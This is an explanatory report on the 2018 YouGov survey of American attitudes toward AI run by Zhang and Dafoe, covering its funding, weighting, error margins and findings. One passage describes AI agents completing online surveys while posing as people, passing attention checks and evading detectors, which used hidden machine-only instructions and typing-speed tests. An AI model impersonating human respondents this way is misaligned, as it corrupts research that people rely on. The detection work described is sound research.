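# The 2019 survey of American public attitudes toward artificial intelligence

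## Who ran the survey, and why

In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov gave 2,000 American adults an online questionnaire about artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a small research group at the University of Oxford, ran the survey, and two political scientists, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published the results in January 2019. Their best-known result, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019), is that 82% of Americans agreed that AI, robots or both require careful management, while 6% disagreed. Yet respondents had only low to moderate confidence in the companies, governments and international bodies that would have to manage them. They also expected AI to advance fast. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would outperform the median human at almost every economically important task.

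### The authors and their institute

Zhang was then a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale and a research affiliate of GovAI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, interviewed Zhang that January as the report's lead author. *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans' Skepticism of AI* (2026), from the Maxwell School, describes Zhang as an associate professor of the politics of AI at Syracuse University. Dafoe directed GovAI and was an associate professor at Oxford, where he had moved from Yale. With Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and others, Zhang and Dafoe had already asked machine-learning researchers when AI would exceed human performance. The public questionnaire covered the same theme, so they could compare the public's forecasts with those of experts.

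GovAI was a young group within the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom that studied humanity's long-run prospects. According to its annual report for 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and had taken the name "Center" to signal its growth. In *About us*, GovAI said it focused on the politics of "transformative AI", meaning advanced systems whose effects might be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Dafoe opened the annual report by calling the governance of AI "the most important global issue of the coming decades".

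The people who chose the questions already had firm views about the stakes, and those views shaped the questionnaire. Alongside hiring software and self-driving cars, respondents read about failures of AI systems that might kill a tenth of humanity, and one answer option about the long-run impact of advanced AI mentioned human extinction. This doesn't make the percentages wrong. A commercial firm recruited the respondents, and the researchers registered their analysis in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans, and published the wording of the questions. But most respondents had probably given some of the subjects little thought before the survey.

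### Who paid

The report names two funders, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures. The Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, the Hewlett Foundation and investor Jim Pallotta created the fund in January 2017 with $27 million. Its first grants were meant to strengthen civil society's voice in AI development, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund Commits $7.6 Million*. GovAI said the grant it worked on with Zhang was $250,000. That is probably not what the 2018 survey cost, since Zhang and Dafoe mention a grant from the fund as support for later, larger surveys, including in Europe and China.

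Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, one of the founders of Facebook. By its own account, it employs no full-time staff and relies on the research and recommendations of two partners, GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, and Open Philanthropy, which advises major donors. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017, a year before the fieldwork, and has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna and Moskovitz account for most of its grantmaking, and the grants it recommends are most commonly awarded by the Good Ventures Foundation. The mention of Good Ventures in the report's acknowledgements therefore most likely refers to a grant that Open Philanthropy proposed, although the report does not state this.

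The same donors supported Dafoe's wider work. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017) records two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for research assistants, travel, salary and other costs. Open Philanthropy later recommended another £323,646 for Dafoe's research at Oxford, and it awarded the Future of Humanity Institute as a whole £13.3 million.

The Facebook connection raises a possible conflict of interest, because the questionnaire asked about confidence in Facebook by name. The results show no sign of its influence, as respondents rated Facebook the least trustworthy of all the organisations listed. The funders' priorities may matter more. One funder was interested in accountability and the public good, the other in risks from advanced AI, and the questionnaire gives ample space to both.

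### What "AI governance" means

AI governance, in the sense relevant to the survey, is the set of rules, institutions and norms that shape how people develop and use AI. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda published two months after the fieldwork, distinguishes it from AI safety. Safety research deals with the technical question of how to build AI, while governance research deals with the setting in which people build and use it, including their incentives, their training and the organisations they work for.

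Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, distinguish a descriptive and a normative use of "governance". The descriptive use covers any processes a society has for making and carrying out decisions, while the normative use covers only good ones, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from the funder Open Philanthropy, also defines the term broadly, to include laws, norms, politics and institutions that are "not just governments". The survey follows this broad usage. It asked about technology companies, universities and the military as well as the federal government, and its 13 "governance challenges" range from data privacy to autonomous weapons, whereas Dafoe's agenda concentrated on extreme risks. The questionnaire introduced the challenges as "potential policy issues related to AI", so respondents did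 not need to know any theory to answer.

### What pollsters already knew

Americans had been answering survey questions about automation at work since the 1950s. Polls on AI itself were much newer, and most of those Zhang and Dafoe cite date from 2017 and 2018. In 2017 the polling company Morning Consult found 51% of Americans in favour of continuing AI research and 31% against. A year later Northeastern University and Gallup found much more optimism, with 77% expecting AI to have a very or mostly positive impact on how people work and live over the next ten years and 23% expecting a negative one.

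The two polls asked about different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. But the Gallup percentages add up to 100, which leaves nobody undecided. That is hard to reconcile with the Morning Consult poll, in which nearly half of respondents said they were unfamiliar with AI. When people know little about a subject, the answers they are given to choose from can considerably affect the results.

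The clearest precedent was Special Eurobarometer 460, a 2017 poll across the European Union. Interviewers asked whether robots and AI are "technologies that require careful management", and 88% of respondents agreed while 7% disagreed. Fewer than half said they had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, so at least a third must have agreed with the statement without recalling any exposure to AI in that time. Zhang and Dafoe reused the statement in their own survey, which let them compare their results directly with Europe's and gave them a question that people can answer without knowing much about AI.

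These polls had already shown some of the social divides that the 2018 survey would find. In the EU, 67% of men viewed AI positively, compared with 54% of women. Among Americans, 44% of women and 30% of men thought AI was unsafe. Among Europeans who struggled to pay their bills most of the time, 40% held negative views of robots and AI, compared with 27% of those who rarely or never struggled.

Earlier polls provided little evidence about who Americans thought should be in charge of AI. In a 2018 poll by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, half of the respondents did not know, or would not say, who "should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed". Other pollsters had asked about trust in institutions but not in connection with AI, so their results did not show whether people would trust the same institutions with it. The Pew Research Center found in 2016 that large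 majorities had confidence in the military and in scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or none in elected officials. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of March 2018, fewer people trusted Facebook with their personal information than trusted Apple, Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

### The gap the authors meant to fill

In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the conference paper that followed the report, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) describe two ways they meant to improve on earlier research. The first was to make attitudes toward different problems comparable. Earlier researchers had mostly studied one problem at a time, such as autonomous weapons or facial recognition. If one pollster asks whether people oppose killer robots and another asks whether the police may scan faces, the two percentages can't show which problem worries the public more. Zhang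 and Dafoe asked the same questions about each of the 13 challenges so that the answers could be compared directly. Respondents rated how likely each challenge was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, in the United States and around the world, and how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledged that a few large surveys, including Eurobarometer's, had covered several problems, but without this uniform wording. Several of the earlier studies they list came out only in 2019, so fewer existed in June 2018 than their literature review suggests.

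The other improvement was to connect AI governance with trust in institutions. Zhang and Dafoe drew on studies of genetically modified food, which had found that people who trust scientists and regulators tend to accept it, while those who distrust the food industry tend to oppose it. Research on nanotechnology had found a similar pattern. AI resembles both in that ordinary people have to rely on experts to judge the risks. If the pattern held for AI, people's confidence in particular institutions would help to predict whether they support it, but Zhang and Dafoe found no such link in their data.

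### Why ask the public at all

Zhang and Dafoe ran the survey mainly because they expected the public "to become more influential over time" on AI, as it had been on American policy on immigration, free trade, international conflicts and climate change. Dafoe's research agenda gives other examples of public influence, including bans on genetically modified crops and nuclear energy. The most instructive is the reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence knew of Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch mattered little. Within months, public alarm had helped to redirect American technology policy, and Congress had set up the agency now called DARPA.

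Sputnik is a good argument that public opinion can override what officials want, but the opinion that moved policy formed after the launch, and a poll from the year before would have missed it. A survey taken in a quiet week could have the same problem. Dafoe seems to have seen this, since the agenda recommends surveys built around hypothetical scenarios and studies of groups who have already lived through something like a wave of job losses. The 2018 survey is mostly conventional, though it includes some experiments on wording and arguments.

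In a later talk, *How social science research can inform AI governance*, Zhang put a moral reason first, which is that the people AI will affect deserve to be heard. That fits the normative sense of governance, in which legitimacy is part of what makes a system good. Another purpose given in the report is to find "opportunities to educate the public" about AI's character, benefits and risks. The two purposes lead to different readings of low public concern, which is a preference to respect if the aim is to listen to people but may be an error to correct if the aim is to educate them.

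Zhang and Dafoe wrote that they had aimed for "breadth over depth", called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive", and promised mainly to report results, but they did not always do so. Respondents ranked harm from AI low among 15 global risks, and Zhang and Dafoe contrasted this with expert assessments and proposed the gap as a fruitful area for public education. That comparison calls for as much caution as the percentages. One of the two expert sources they cite came from the Future of Humanity Institute itself. The other was a World Economic Forum survey, and they note in a footnote that its experts also rated the adverse consequences of new technology as less likely and less damaging than other risks.

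### Why a survey of 2018 carries the date 2019

The work began with a pilot on 13 and 14 July 2017 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. YouGov carried out the main survey from 6 to 14 June 2018. The report came out in January 2019, as a document and as web pages. Its appendix summarizes the data, with counts of the answers before any statistical weighting. GovAI also lists among its 2019 work a paper Zhang wrote for Brookings, *Public Opinion Lessons for AI Regulation*. In it, Zhang argued that Americans generally agree that AI should be carefully managed but disagree about particular rules, such as those on police use of facial recognition.

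The conference paper, which focuses on the governance challenges and trust, was presented in February 2020 at a meeting on AI, ethics and society. Its title page is dated 1 January 2020, but the Future of Humanity Institute's *Publications* lists it under 2019.

People usually cite a survey by the year of its report, and Zhang and Dafoe's recommended citation uses 2019. The fieldwork took place in June 2018, seven months before publication, which affects how to read two sets of answers. Respondents gave their views of Facebook only weeks after its chief executive had testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Their estimates of what would happen "within 10 years" cover the period from June 2018 to June 2028.

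## How 2,000 answers were made to stand for the country

YouGov interviewed 2,387 people for the survey in June 2018 and kept the answers of 2,000. All of them belonged to its opt-in panel, whose members have signed up to answer online surveys. Such volunteers are not a cross-section of the country, so YouGov selected and weighted them to resemble one. The Center for the Governance of AI describes the procedure in *Appendix A* of the report.

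### Matching and weighting

YouGov first built a sampling frame, a list of records representing the adult population, from the 2016 American Community Survey, a very large survey that the Census Bureau runs every year. It divided the individual records into groups and drew at random within each group, giving records that represent more Americans a greater chance of selection. This draw selected only census records, and nobody asked the people behind them about AI. Zhang and Dafoe write in the conference paper that YouGov "drew a random sample from the U.S. adult population", which can be misread to mean that randomly chosen Americans took the survey.

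YouGov then used sample matching to find, among its 2,387 interviewees, people who resembled those in the frame in gender, age, race and education. The best match for a 44-year-old black woman with a two-year college degree, for example, was an interviewee with the same or nearly the same characteristics. YouGov dropped the remaining 387 interviewees from the data.

Matching left some differences between the sample and the frame, which YouGov corrected with weights that make one person's answers count for more than another's. It pooled the 2,000 respondents with the frame and estimated how likely a person of a given age, gender, race or ethnicity, education and region was to come from the frame. YouGov then divided these estimates, called propensity scores, into ten bands, each containing a tenth of the frame, and weighted the respondents so that each band also made up a tenth of the sample.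 If a band held only 160 of the 2,000 respondents, or 8%, each of them would get a weight of 10/8, or 1.25. In a band with 240 respondents, each would get a weight of 0.83.

Finally, YouGov adjusted the weights to the 2016 presidential vote and to a four-way table of gender, age, race and education. With two genders and four categories for each of the other characteristics, the table has 128 cells, so the average cell held fewer than 16 respondents. Weighting to the combined table corrects errors that weighting to each characteristic separately would miss, since a sample can have the right number of young people and the right number of graduates but too many young graduates. The vote adjustment accounted for politics, which the matching had left out.

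The weights changed the results very little. Zhang and Dafoe print weighted and unweighted percentages side by side, and the two differ by less than one percentage point for every answer to their questions about whether people supported high-level machine intelligence and what they expected it to do to humanity. Views differed considerably by gender and education, so the most likely reason is that matching had already corrected most of the imbalance in the sample.

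### What "nationally representative" means here

The report calls the survey "nationally representative". For a random sample, that description is based on how people are selected. The Pew Research Center, for example, recruits its American Trends Panel by drawing home addresses at random across the country, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection. The 2018 survey used YouGov's panel, and Americans who had never joined it had no chance of taking part. For this survey, the claim is that the weighted respondents resemble American adults in age, gender, race, education, region and past vote. Treating their answers as the country's opinions requires assuming that panel members think about AI much as similar people outside the panel do.

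People who answer online surveys for rewards may be more at ease with computers than other Americans, and YouGov neither matched nor weighted the sample on technical experience. Of the 2,000 respondents, 735 (37%) said they had computer science or programming experience, and this group was 27 percentage points more likely than the rest to support developing AI. If the true share in the population were, hypothetically, 27%, the survey would overstate support by nearly three points, which could exceed the sampling error.

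Random samples have a similar problem, because many of the people selected refuse to take part and may differ from those who agree, though the pollster at least knows whom it invited.

### False answers

Some panel members, whom the Pew Research Center calls "bogus respondents", click through surveys without trying to answer truthfully. Panels usually pay per survey, which rewards people for finishing as many as possible. Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, and in a 2023 Pew study the errors for those two groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the population as a whole.

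A poll by YouGov and the *Economist* in December 2023 seemed to show that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* recounts that very few young people denied it when Pew put the question to its random-sample panel. In another Pew test, 12% of young opt-in respondents said they were licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over.

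False answers distort rare opinions far more than common ones. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 people in the 2018 survey answered falsely. If all 100 said they agreed that AI needs careful management, the share of honest respondents who agreed would be 81% instead of the reported 82%. If all 100 said they disagreed, the share of honest respondents who disagreed would be 1% instead of the reported 6%.

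YouGov has since disowned one of its own results. Its 2024 survey for the Bible Society, a British charity, found that 12% of people went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018, and that churchgoing among young adults had more than tripled. Random samples showed no such revival. According to the Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026), the British Social Attitudes survey found that churchgoing Christians fell from 12% to 9% of adults over the same years, and from 8% to 6% of those aged 18 to 34. YouGov accepted full responsibility in its *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*. It had found enough fraudulent respondents in the groups the study emphasised to shift the key result by a few points, and it admitted that it had not used some anti-fraud measures properly. The Bible Society retracted the study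 in March 2026.

The Bible Society case is only indirect evidence of the AI survey's quality. The Bible Society study had an unusual design, with quotas for young people by ethnic group and extra churchgoers. YouGov explains that fraud does the most damage among hard-to-reach people, because few genuine panellists are available. It also says attacks have grown over the past several years, so the problem was probably smaller in 2018. Still, YouGov recruited both samples, and the AI survey's results for young adults deserve more caution than its overall results.

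Screening people out afterwards is not a simple fix. The Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods. One, which kept only people who could be found in voter records, made the estimates worse because it removed genuine respondents.

### Answers written by AI

A newer worry is that some survey respondents may not be people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that gave coherent answers to surveys and passed attention checks, and he called such agents a potential "existential threat" to online survey research. No AI system could have done this in June 2018, so the problem doesn't affect the answers Zhang and Dafoe collected. But if someone repeats the 2018 questions on an opt-in panel today, some of the apparent change in opinion could come from AI-generated answers.

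How often AI agents answer online surveys depends heavily on the platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people they had met in person. The lead author is Grace Zhang, not the Baobao Zhang of the 2018 survey. They kept the five tests that caught agents but rarely flagged humans. One flagged typing that was too fast or too even, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They then ran the tests on seven platforms, which did not include YouGov. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

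Those figures only approximate the number of machines, since a person who pastes in text can also fail. Still, the suspect answers affected results. Respondents on the Mechanical Turk service seemed much more accepting of using AI to fill in surveys than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test. The researchers also commissioned an agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance. It was never caught, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1.

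Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the alarm is overstated. They say that an agent completing one survey from a link does not prove that it could join a managed panel, keep up a believable identity for months and avoid checks for coordinated accounts. They also distinguish such agents from people who get help from a chatbot, which they see as a more ordinary problem with known remedies. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the low failure rate on Prolific fits their argument.

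Help from chatbots may be much more widespread. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study, also on Prolific, in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote their answers. People also have less reason to use a chatbot for multiple-choice questions, as most of the questions in the 2018 survey were.

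### The case for a matched panel

Despite these criticisms, a matched panel offers a large and varied sample at a price a small research group can afford, and YouGov can correct it for every characteristic it has measured. YouGov also argues that owning its panel lets it follow each member over time, and it reports that fewer than 1% of its British panellists now fail its fraud checks. That figure is the company's own, and it comes from a different country and a later date than the 2019 American survey. Pew has an interest too, since it runs a random-sample panel and its critiques favour that method.

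The better argument for using a matched panel here is that much of Zhang and Dafoe's survey consists of comparisons, such as whether people have more confidence in the military than in Facebook, or whether a warning about war changes their minds. If panel members are a little too fond of technology, that may raise all the ratings without changing their order. In a survey experiment, the researchers assign the texts at random, so the groups that read them are alike whoever the respondents are, although the effect could still differ in the wider population. But an unrepresentative panel could distort an overall figure such as "41% support developing AI."

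### Splitting the questions

Zhang and Dafoe's lists were too long to give everyone in full, so the survey software picked five items at random from each list for each person. Each of the 15 organisations rated on developing AI therefore had an average of 2,000 × 5/15, or about 667 raters. The actual numbers ranged from 597 for Microsoft to 730 for the CIA. For the 13 governance challenges, the average was 2,000 × 5/13, or about 769.

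The software assigned organizations to respondents at random, so the people who rated Microsoft should differ only by chance from those who rated the CIA, and the two average ratings can be compared.

The written description wrongly says that the question about managing AI also listed 15 organisations. The results cover 13, and the numbers of raters for those 13 add up to exactly 10,000, or five for each of the 2,000 respondents, so the list had 13 entries. Something also went wrong with the list of global risks, where 1,073 people rated food crises and only 573 rated AI. With each person rating five of the 15 risks, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

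Five ratings from one person are less informative than five ratings from five people, because someone who distrusts one institution often distrusts others. Zhang and Dafoe accounted for this with cluster-robust standard errors, which treat each respondent's answers as a group when calculating uncertainty.

### Margins of error

A margin of error describes how far a percentage may be off because a different draw of people would have given slightly different answers. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

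1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error is widest when the estimated proportion is one half. It is then about 2.2 percentage points for all 2,000 respondents and 3.9 points for the 638 who rated their confidence in the military to develop AI. A comparison of two organisations includes the uncertainty in both estimates, so if each had a separate group of 638 raters, the margin for the gap between them would be about 5.5 points.

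Weighting widens these margins, because a sample in which some people count more than others provides less information than an equally weighted sample of the same size. For the 1,073 respondents to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* survey of March 2024, the formula gives a margin of 3.0 points, but YouGov stated 3.9. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) gives a "design effect" of 1.68 for its survey of 1,330 adults, which means that the variance is 1.68 times that of a simple random sample and the margin is about 1.3 times as wide (the square root of 1.68). The same factor would raise the 2018 margins to about 2.8 points for the full sample and 5 points for 638 people. The real increase may have been smaller, because the weights changed the percentages so little.

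Estimates for small groups are much less certain. Only 176 respondents were 73 or older, which gives a margin of error of 7.4 percentage points before weighting. Each person saw five of the 13 governance challenges, so about 68 people of that age rated each one, and the margin grows to 12 points.

Even the wider margins of error account only for random sampling error. They leave out the possibility that panel members differ from other Americans, and surveying more panel members would not remove it.

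### Guarding against chance findings

A researcher who searches long enough through 2,000 people's answers to dozens of questions, with 11 ways of dividing the sample, will find patterns that arose by chance. Zhang and Dafoe reduced this risk by pre-registering nearly all of their analysis, which lets readers check the results against the plan. An exception is their finding that confidence in institutions doesn't predict support for AI, which they label exploratory.

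Zhang and Dafoe also corrected for running several tests at once. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs 13 independent tests at that threshold has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm if there are no real effects. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.4% for each of the 13. They used it when they tested whether people thought each governance challenge was more likely to affect the world than the United States. For data privacy, chance would produce a difference at least as large 1% of the time, so the result was significant before the correction but not after it.

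The survey's tables showing which kinds of people support AI apply the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each table has 19 demographic coefficients, so about one would look significant even if none of the characteristics mattered. The strongest differences are reliable, but a result that barely meets the threshold is weak evidence.

### What happened to "don't know"

Almost every question offered "don't know" as an answer. Zhang and Dafoe show these answers as a separate category when they report percentages. When they calculate averages or the effects of an experiment, they replace each "don't know" or missing answer with the average answer of the whole sample. If more than 10% of the answers to a question were "don't know" or missing, they also add a variable to the analysis that marks those respondents.

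The survey's researchers based the approach on the written procedures of a laboratory at Columbia University. *Green-Lab-SOP*, by Coppock, Green and Lin, describes these procedures as defaults for decisions not already settled in a pre-registered plan.

Replacing missing answers with the overall average keeps all 2,000 people in the analysis, but it pulls group averages toward the overall average. For example, a survey might ask 200 people to rate an organisation from 0 to 3, after showing a warning to half of them. In each group of 100, 80 people give a rating and 20 say they don't know. The ratings average 2.0 among those who read the warning and 1.0 among the others, so the overall average is 1.5. Replacing the 40 missing answers with 1.5 changes the group averages to 1.9 and 1.1. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8, a loss of 20%, which equals the share of people who didn't know.

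Recoding also makes results look more precise than they are, because it counts people who gave no opinion as if they had all given the average answer. When about a fifth of respondents answer "don't know", as they did for some of the less familiar organisations in the survey, a simple margin of error comes out about a fifth too narrow. Recoding also explains why the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 54%, which was not one of the coded answers, and it slightly weakens the measured effects in the arms-race experiment.

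A different problem would arise if an experimental text led people to say "don't know". As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data* explains, an estimated effect is biased when missing answers are related to what people would have answered. Zhang and Dafoe found no significant differences between the groups in how often people said "don't know". In the arms-race experiment, for example, between 12% and 14% of each group gave no opinion on military investment. The similar rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have given no opinion in each group.

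### Who was paying attention

Half of the respondents finished within 13 minutes, but the mean was 105 minutes, presumably because some people left the questionnaire open and came back hours later. Zhang and Dafoe used completion time to look for inattention in the answers to a question that listed ten products and asked which of them use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Many people had skipped obvious answers. Even among those asked about robotics, only 68% ticked industrial robots.

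Zhang and Dafoe's figures link skipped items only to finishing the survey quickly, although they conclude that taking too long also predicts them. In their model, each extra minute adds 0.14 ticked items, and each minute of distance from the median, in either direction, subtracts 0.14. The two effects cancel out for slow respondents but add up for fast ones, so a person who finished in eight minutes ticked about 1.4 fewer products than someone who took 13. The main analysis kept the fast finishers among its 2,000 respondents, so their answers are part of every total in the report.

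Readers can check how much this matters, because the report's data and code are public. They are in the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive for research data, under the title "Replication Data for: Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends". Anyone can use Zhang and Dafoe's files to rerun the analysis without the fastest respondents or the "don't know" answers. By contrast, the Pew Research Center could not find a full public dataset for any of the British opt-in surveys on religion that it examined.

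## Support for AI and the wish to see it carefully managed

In the survey, 41% of Americans supported the development of AI, and 82% agreed that it requires careful management. Since the two percentages add up to 123, at least 23% of respondents, more than half of the supporters, must have held both views.

### Support for developing AI

Respondents first read a definition of AI as computer systems that "perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence" and can do so without explicit human instructions. Each person also saw five current uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 14. Respondents then said how much they supported or opposed "the development of AI".

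According to the report's chapter *General attitudes toward AI*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, 41% of respondents supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither and 10% said they didn't know. Supporters outnumbered opponents by nearly two to one, but only 13% were strongly in favour and 9% strongly against.

The examples probably raised support for AI a little. Most of the 14 are useful or harmless, such as translating languages, blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer and playing computer games, and none involves weapons or police surveillance. The two most likely to cause unease are arguably identifying people from their photos and helping to run factories and warehouses, and about 40% of respondents would have seen neither. But all respondents had started the questionnaire by rating global risks such as wars and epidemics, which for some included the harmful consequences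 of AI. This may have made some answers less favorable.

### Who supported it

Support varied widely between groups. Zhang and Dafoe used a multiple regression to see which differences remained after controlling for the other characteristics they had measured. The coefficients below come from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*.

| Characteristic | Higher support | Lower support | Regression coefficient |
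|---|---|---|---|
| Computing experience | 58% with | 31% without | 0.30 |
| Education | 57% of four-year college graduates | 29% with high school or less | 0.18 |
| Gender | 47% of men | 35% of women | 0.17 |
| Household income | 59% above $100,000 | 33% below $30,000 | 0.16 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations of support, each about 1.1 points on the five-point answer scale. The coefficient for computing experience is therefore about a third of the step from "neither support nor oppose" to "somewhat support".

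All four differences remained in the regression, but the one for income was weaker. The raw gap for income is almost as wide as the gap for computing experience, yet its coefficient is only about half as large and barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. Much of the raw income gap therefore reflects other differences between rich and poor respondents, such as education. In the regression, support was also higher among Democrats than Republicans, among people with no religion than Christians, and among people under 38 than those between 38 and 72. Race and employment made no detectable difference. Judging by the model's F-statistic, all these characteristics together account for only about a tenth of the variation in support.

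"Computing experience" is also a loose category. Zhang and Dafoe call it "CS or programming experience", but only 11% of respondents said they had programmed. A quarter had taken at least one college course in computer science, and the size of the group (735 people) implies that one such course was enough to belong to it. A degree in computer science or engineering added nothing detectable once the model accounted for this broader experience. The result therefore applies more to people with some exposure to computing than to professional programmers.

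Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic about AI. An OECD analysis had found that women, people with little education and people on low incomes face a higher risk of automation. The regression results offer little support for this explanation, since people with jobs were no less supportive of AI than people without them, and respondents aged 54 to 72, many of them retired, were less supportive than the young. Zhang and Dafoe's second explanation for the gender gap seems more convincing. American women had also been warier than men of genetically modified food, nuclear power and fracking, none of which threatens to replace them at work.

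### The careful-management question

The 82% comes from a survey experiment with three randomly assigned versions of the Eurobarometer statement. One group read that AI "is a technology that requires careful management", another read the same about robots, and a third read it about AI and robots together. Respondents could answer "totally agree", "tend to agree", "tend to disagree", "totally disagree" or "I don't know". Agreement was 84% for AI and 82% for each of the other two versions. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and since each version had more than 650 respondents, a large effect would have shown up. Zhang and Dafoe therefore combined the three groups. Overall, 82% agreed, 6% disagreed and 12% didn't know.

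In the EU, 88% agreed and 7% disagreed in 2017. The United States ranked near the bottom of the international table, but almost the whole gap comes from the larger share of Americans without an opinion, since only 5% of Europeans didn't know. Among those who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places, and the share who "totally" agreed was nearly the same, at 52% in the United States and 53% in the EU. Agreement varied much more between European countries than between the United States and the EU, ranging from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands.

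### How much agreement means

The statement that a powerful technology needs careful management is hard to disagree with, because it doesn't mention a law, a cost, a delay or anyone who would do the managing. People who want Congress to license AI companies can agree with it, and so can people who think those companies should be left to check their own products. Even an opponent of all regulation might agree, since "management" can mean competent engineering.

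The form of the question also favours agreement. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, particularly when they have not thought about the subject. Pollsters can check for this by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, for example that AI can safely develop without special care. Zhang and Dafoe varied only the name of the technology, so we can't tell from their experiment how many people would have agreed with both statements. The question also had no neutral option. When asked about support for AI, 28% had chosen "neither support nor oppose", but here anyone without a clear view had to agree, disagree or say "I don't know".

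Later research found that support depends heavily on how the question is worded. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, asked 3,524 American adults about both careful management and government regulation. More people supported regulation than opposed it, but far fewer supported regulation than careful management, according to Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the polling. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about regulating particular uses of AI, support hovered below 50%, and many people took no side. The exception was autonomous weapons, which a majority wanted regulated.

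So the 82% is good evidence that few Americans thought AI could be left unmanaged. Policy writers have also used it to support particular policies, but it is poor evidence for any of them.

### What people thought AI was

Respondents also differed in what they understood by "AI". The question about ten products, which Zhang and Dafoe also used to look for inattention, was itself an experiment. Each person saw only one of the four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics), without a definition. All ten products used AI or machine learning. These are the answers of the 493 people who saw the term "artificial intelligence":

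| Product | Share who said it uses AI |
|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% |
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% |
| Smart speakers | 55% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% |
| Industrial robots | 40% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% |
| Google Search | 36% |
| Google Translate | 29% |
| Film and book recommendations | 28% |

People mostly recognised AI in machines that talk or move by themselves, and missed it in software they were more likely to use every day. Inattention explains part of this, but not why the answers varied so much with the term used. Of those asked about AI, 36% said that Google Search uses it, compared with 45% of those asked about machine learning and 52% of those asked about automation. Many people apparently knew that a search engine does something automatic but didn't think of it as artificial intelligence.

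Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to a general habit of thinking of AI as something like a person. In a 2018 British survey, 42% of respondents described AI as computers performing tasks that resemble human thinking, and 25% mentioned robots. However, 72% of AI researchers surveyed in 2019 preferred definitions based on mathematical problem-solving and technical function. Zhang suggests that films, television and news reports encourage the public's view of AI. Another possible cause is the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a technology as AI once it works and becomes familiar.

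The questionnaire, as printed, asked which products use AI before it asked about support, so people gave their own idea of AI first and read the official definition afterwards. The 14 examples that came with the definition included translation, predicting Google searches and predicting which films someone will watch, which are close to the products that most people had failed to recognise as AI. The 41% therefore measures support among people who had just learned that AI was more ordinary than many of them thought. A poll that asked about "AI" without defining it might have got a different result, because more people would have had robots and driverless cars in mind. Zhang criticises such questions more broadly for presenting AI without any context, such as who is using it and what for. People who support using AI to diagnose cancer may oppose using it to choose whom to arrest, and a single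 figure for "AI" doesn't show that difference.

### Jobs

The survey also asked whether "automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate". About a quarter of respondents agreed, about half disagreed and about a quarter didn't know. Some saw the statement without a time frame, and others saw it with one of 10, 20 or 50 years, but this made no significant difference to their answers.

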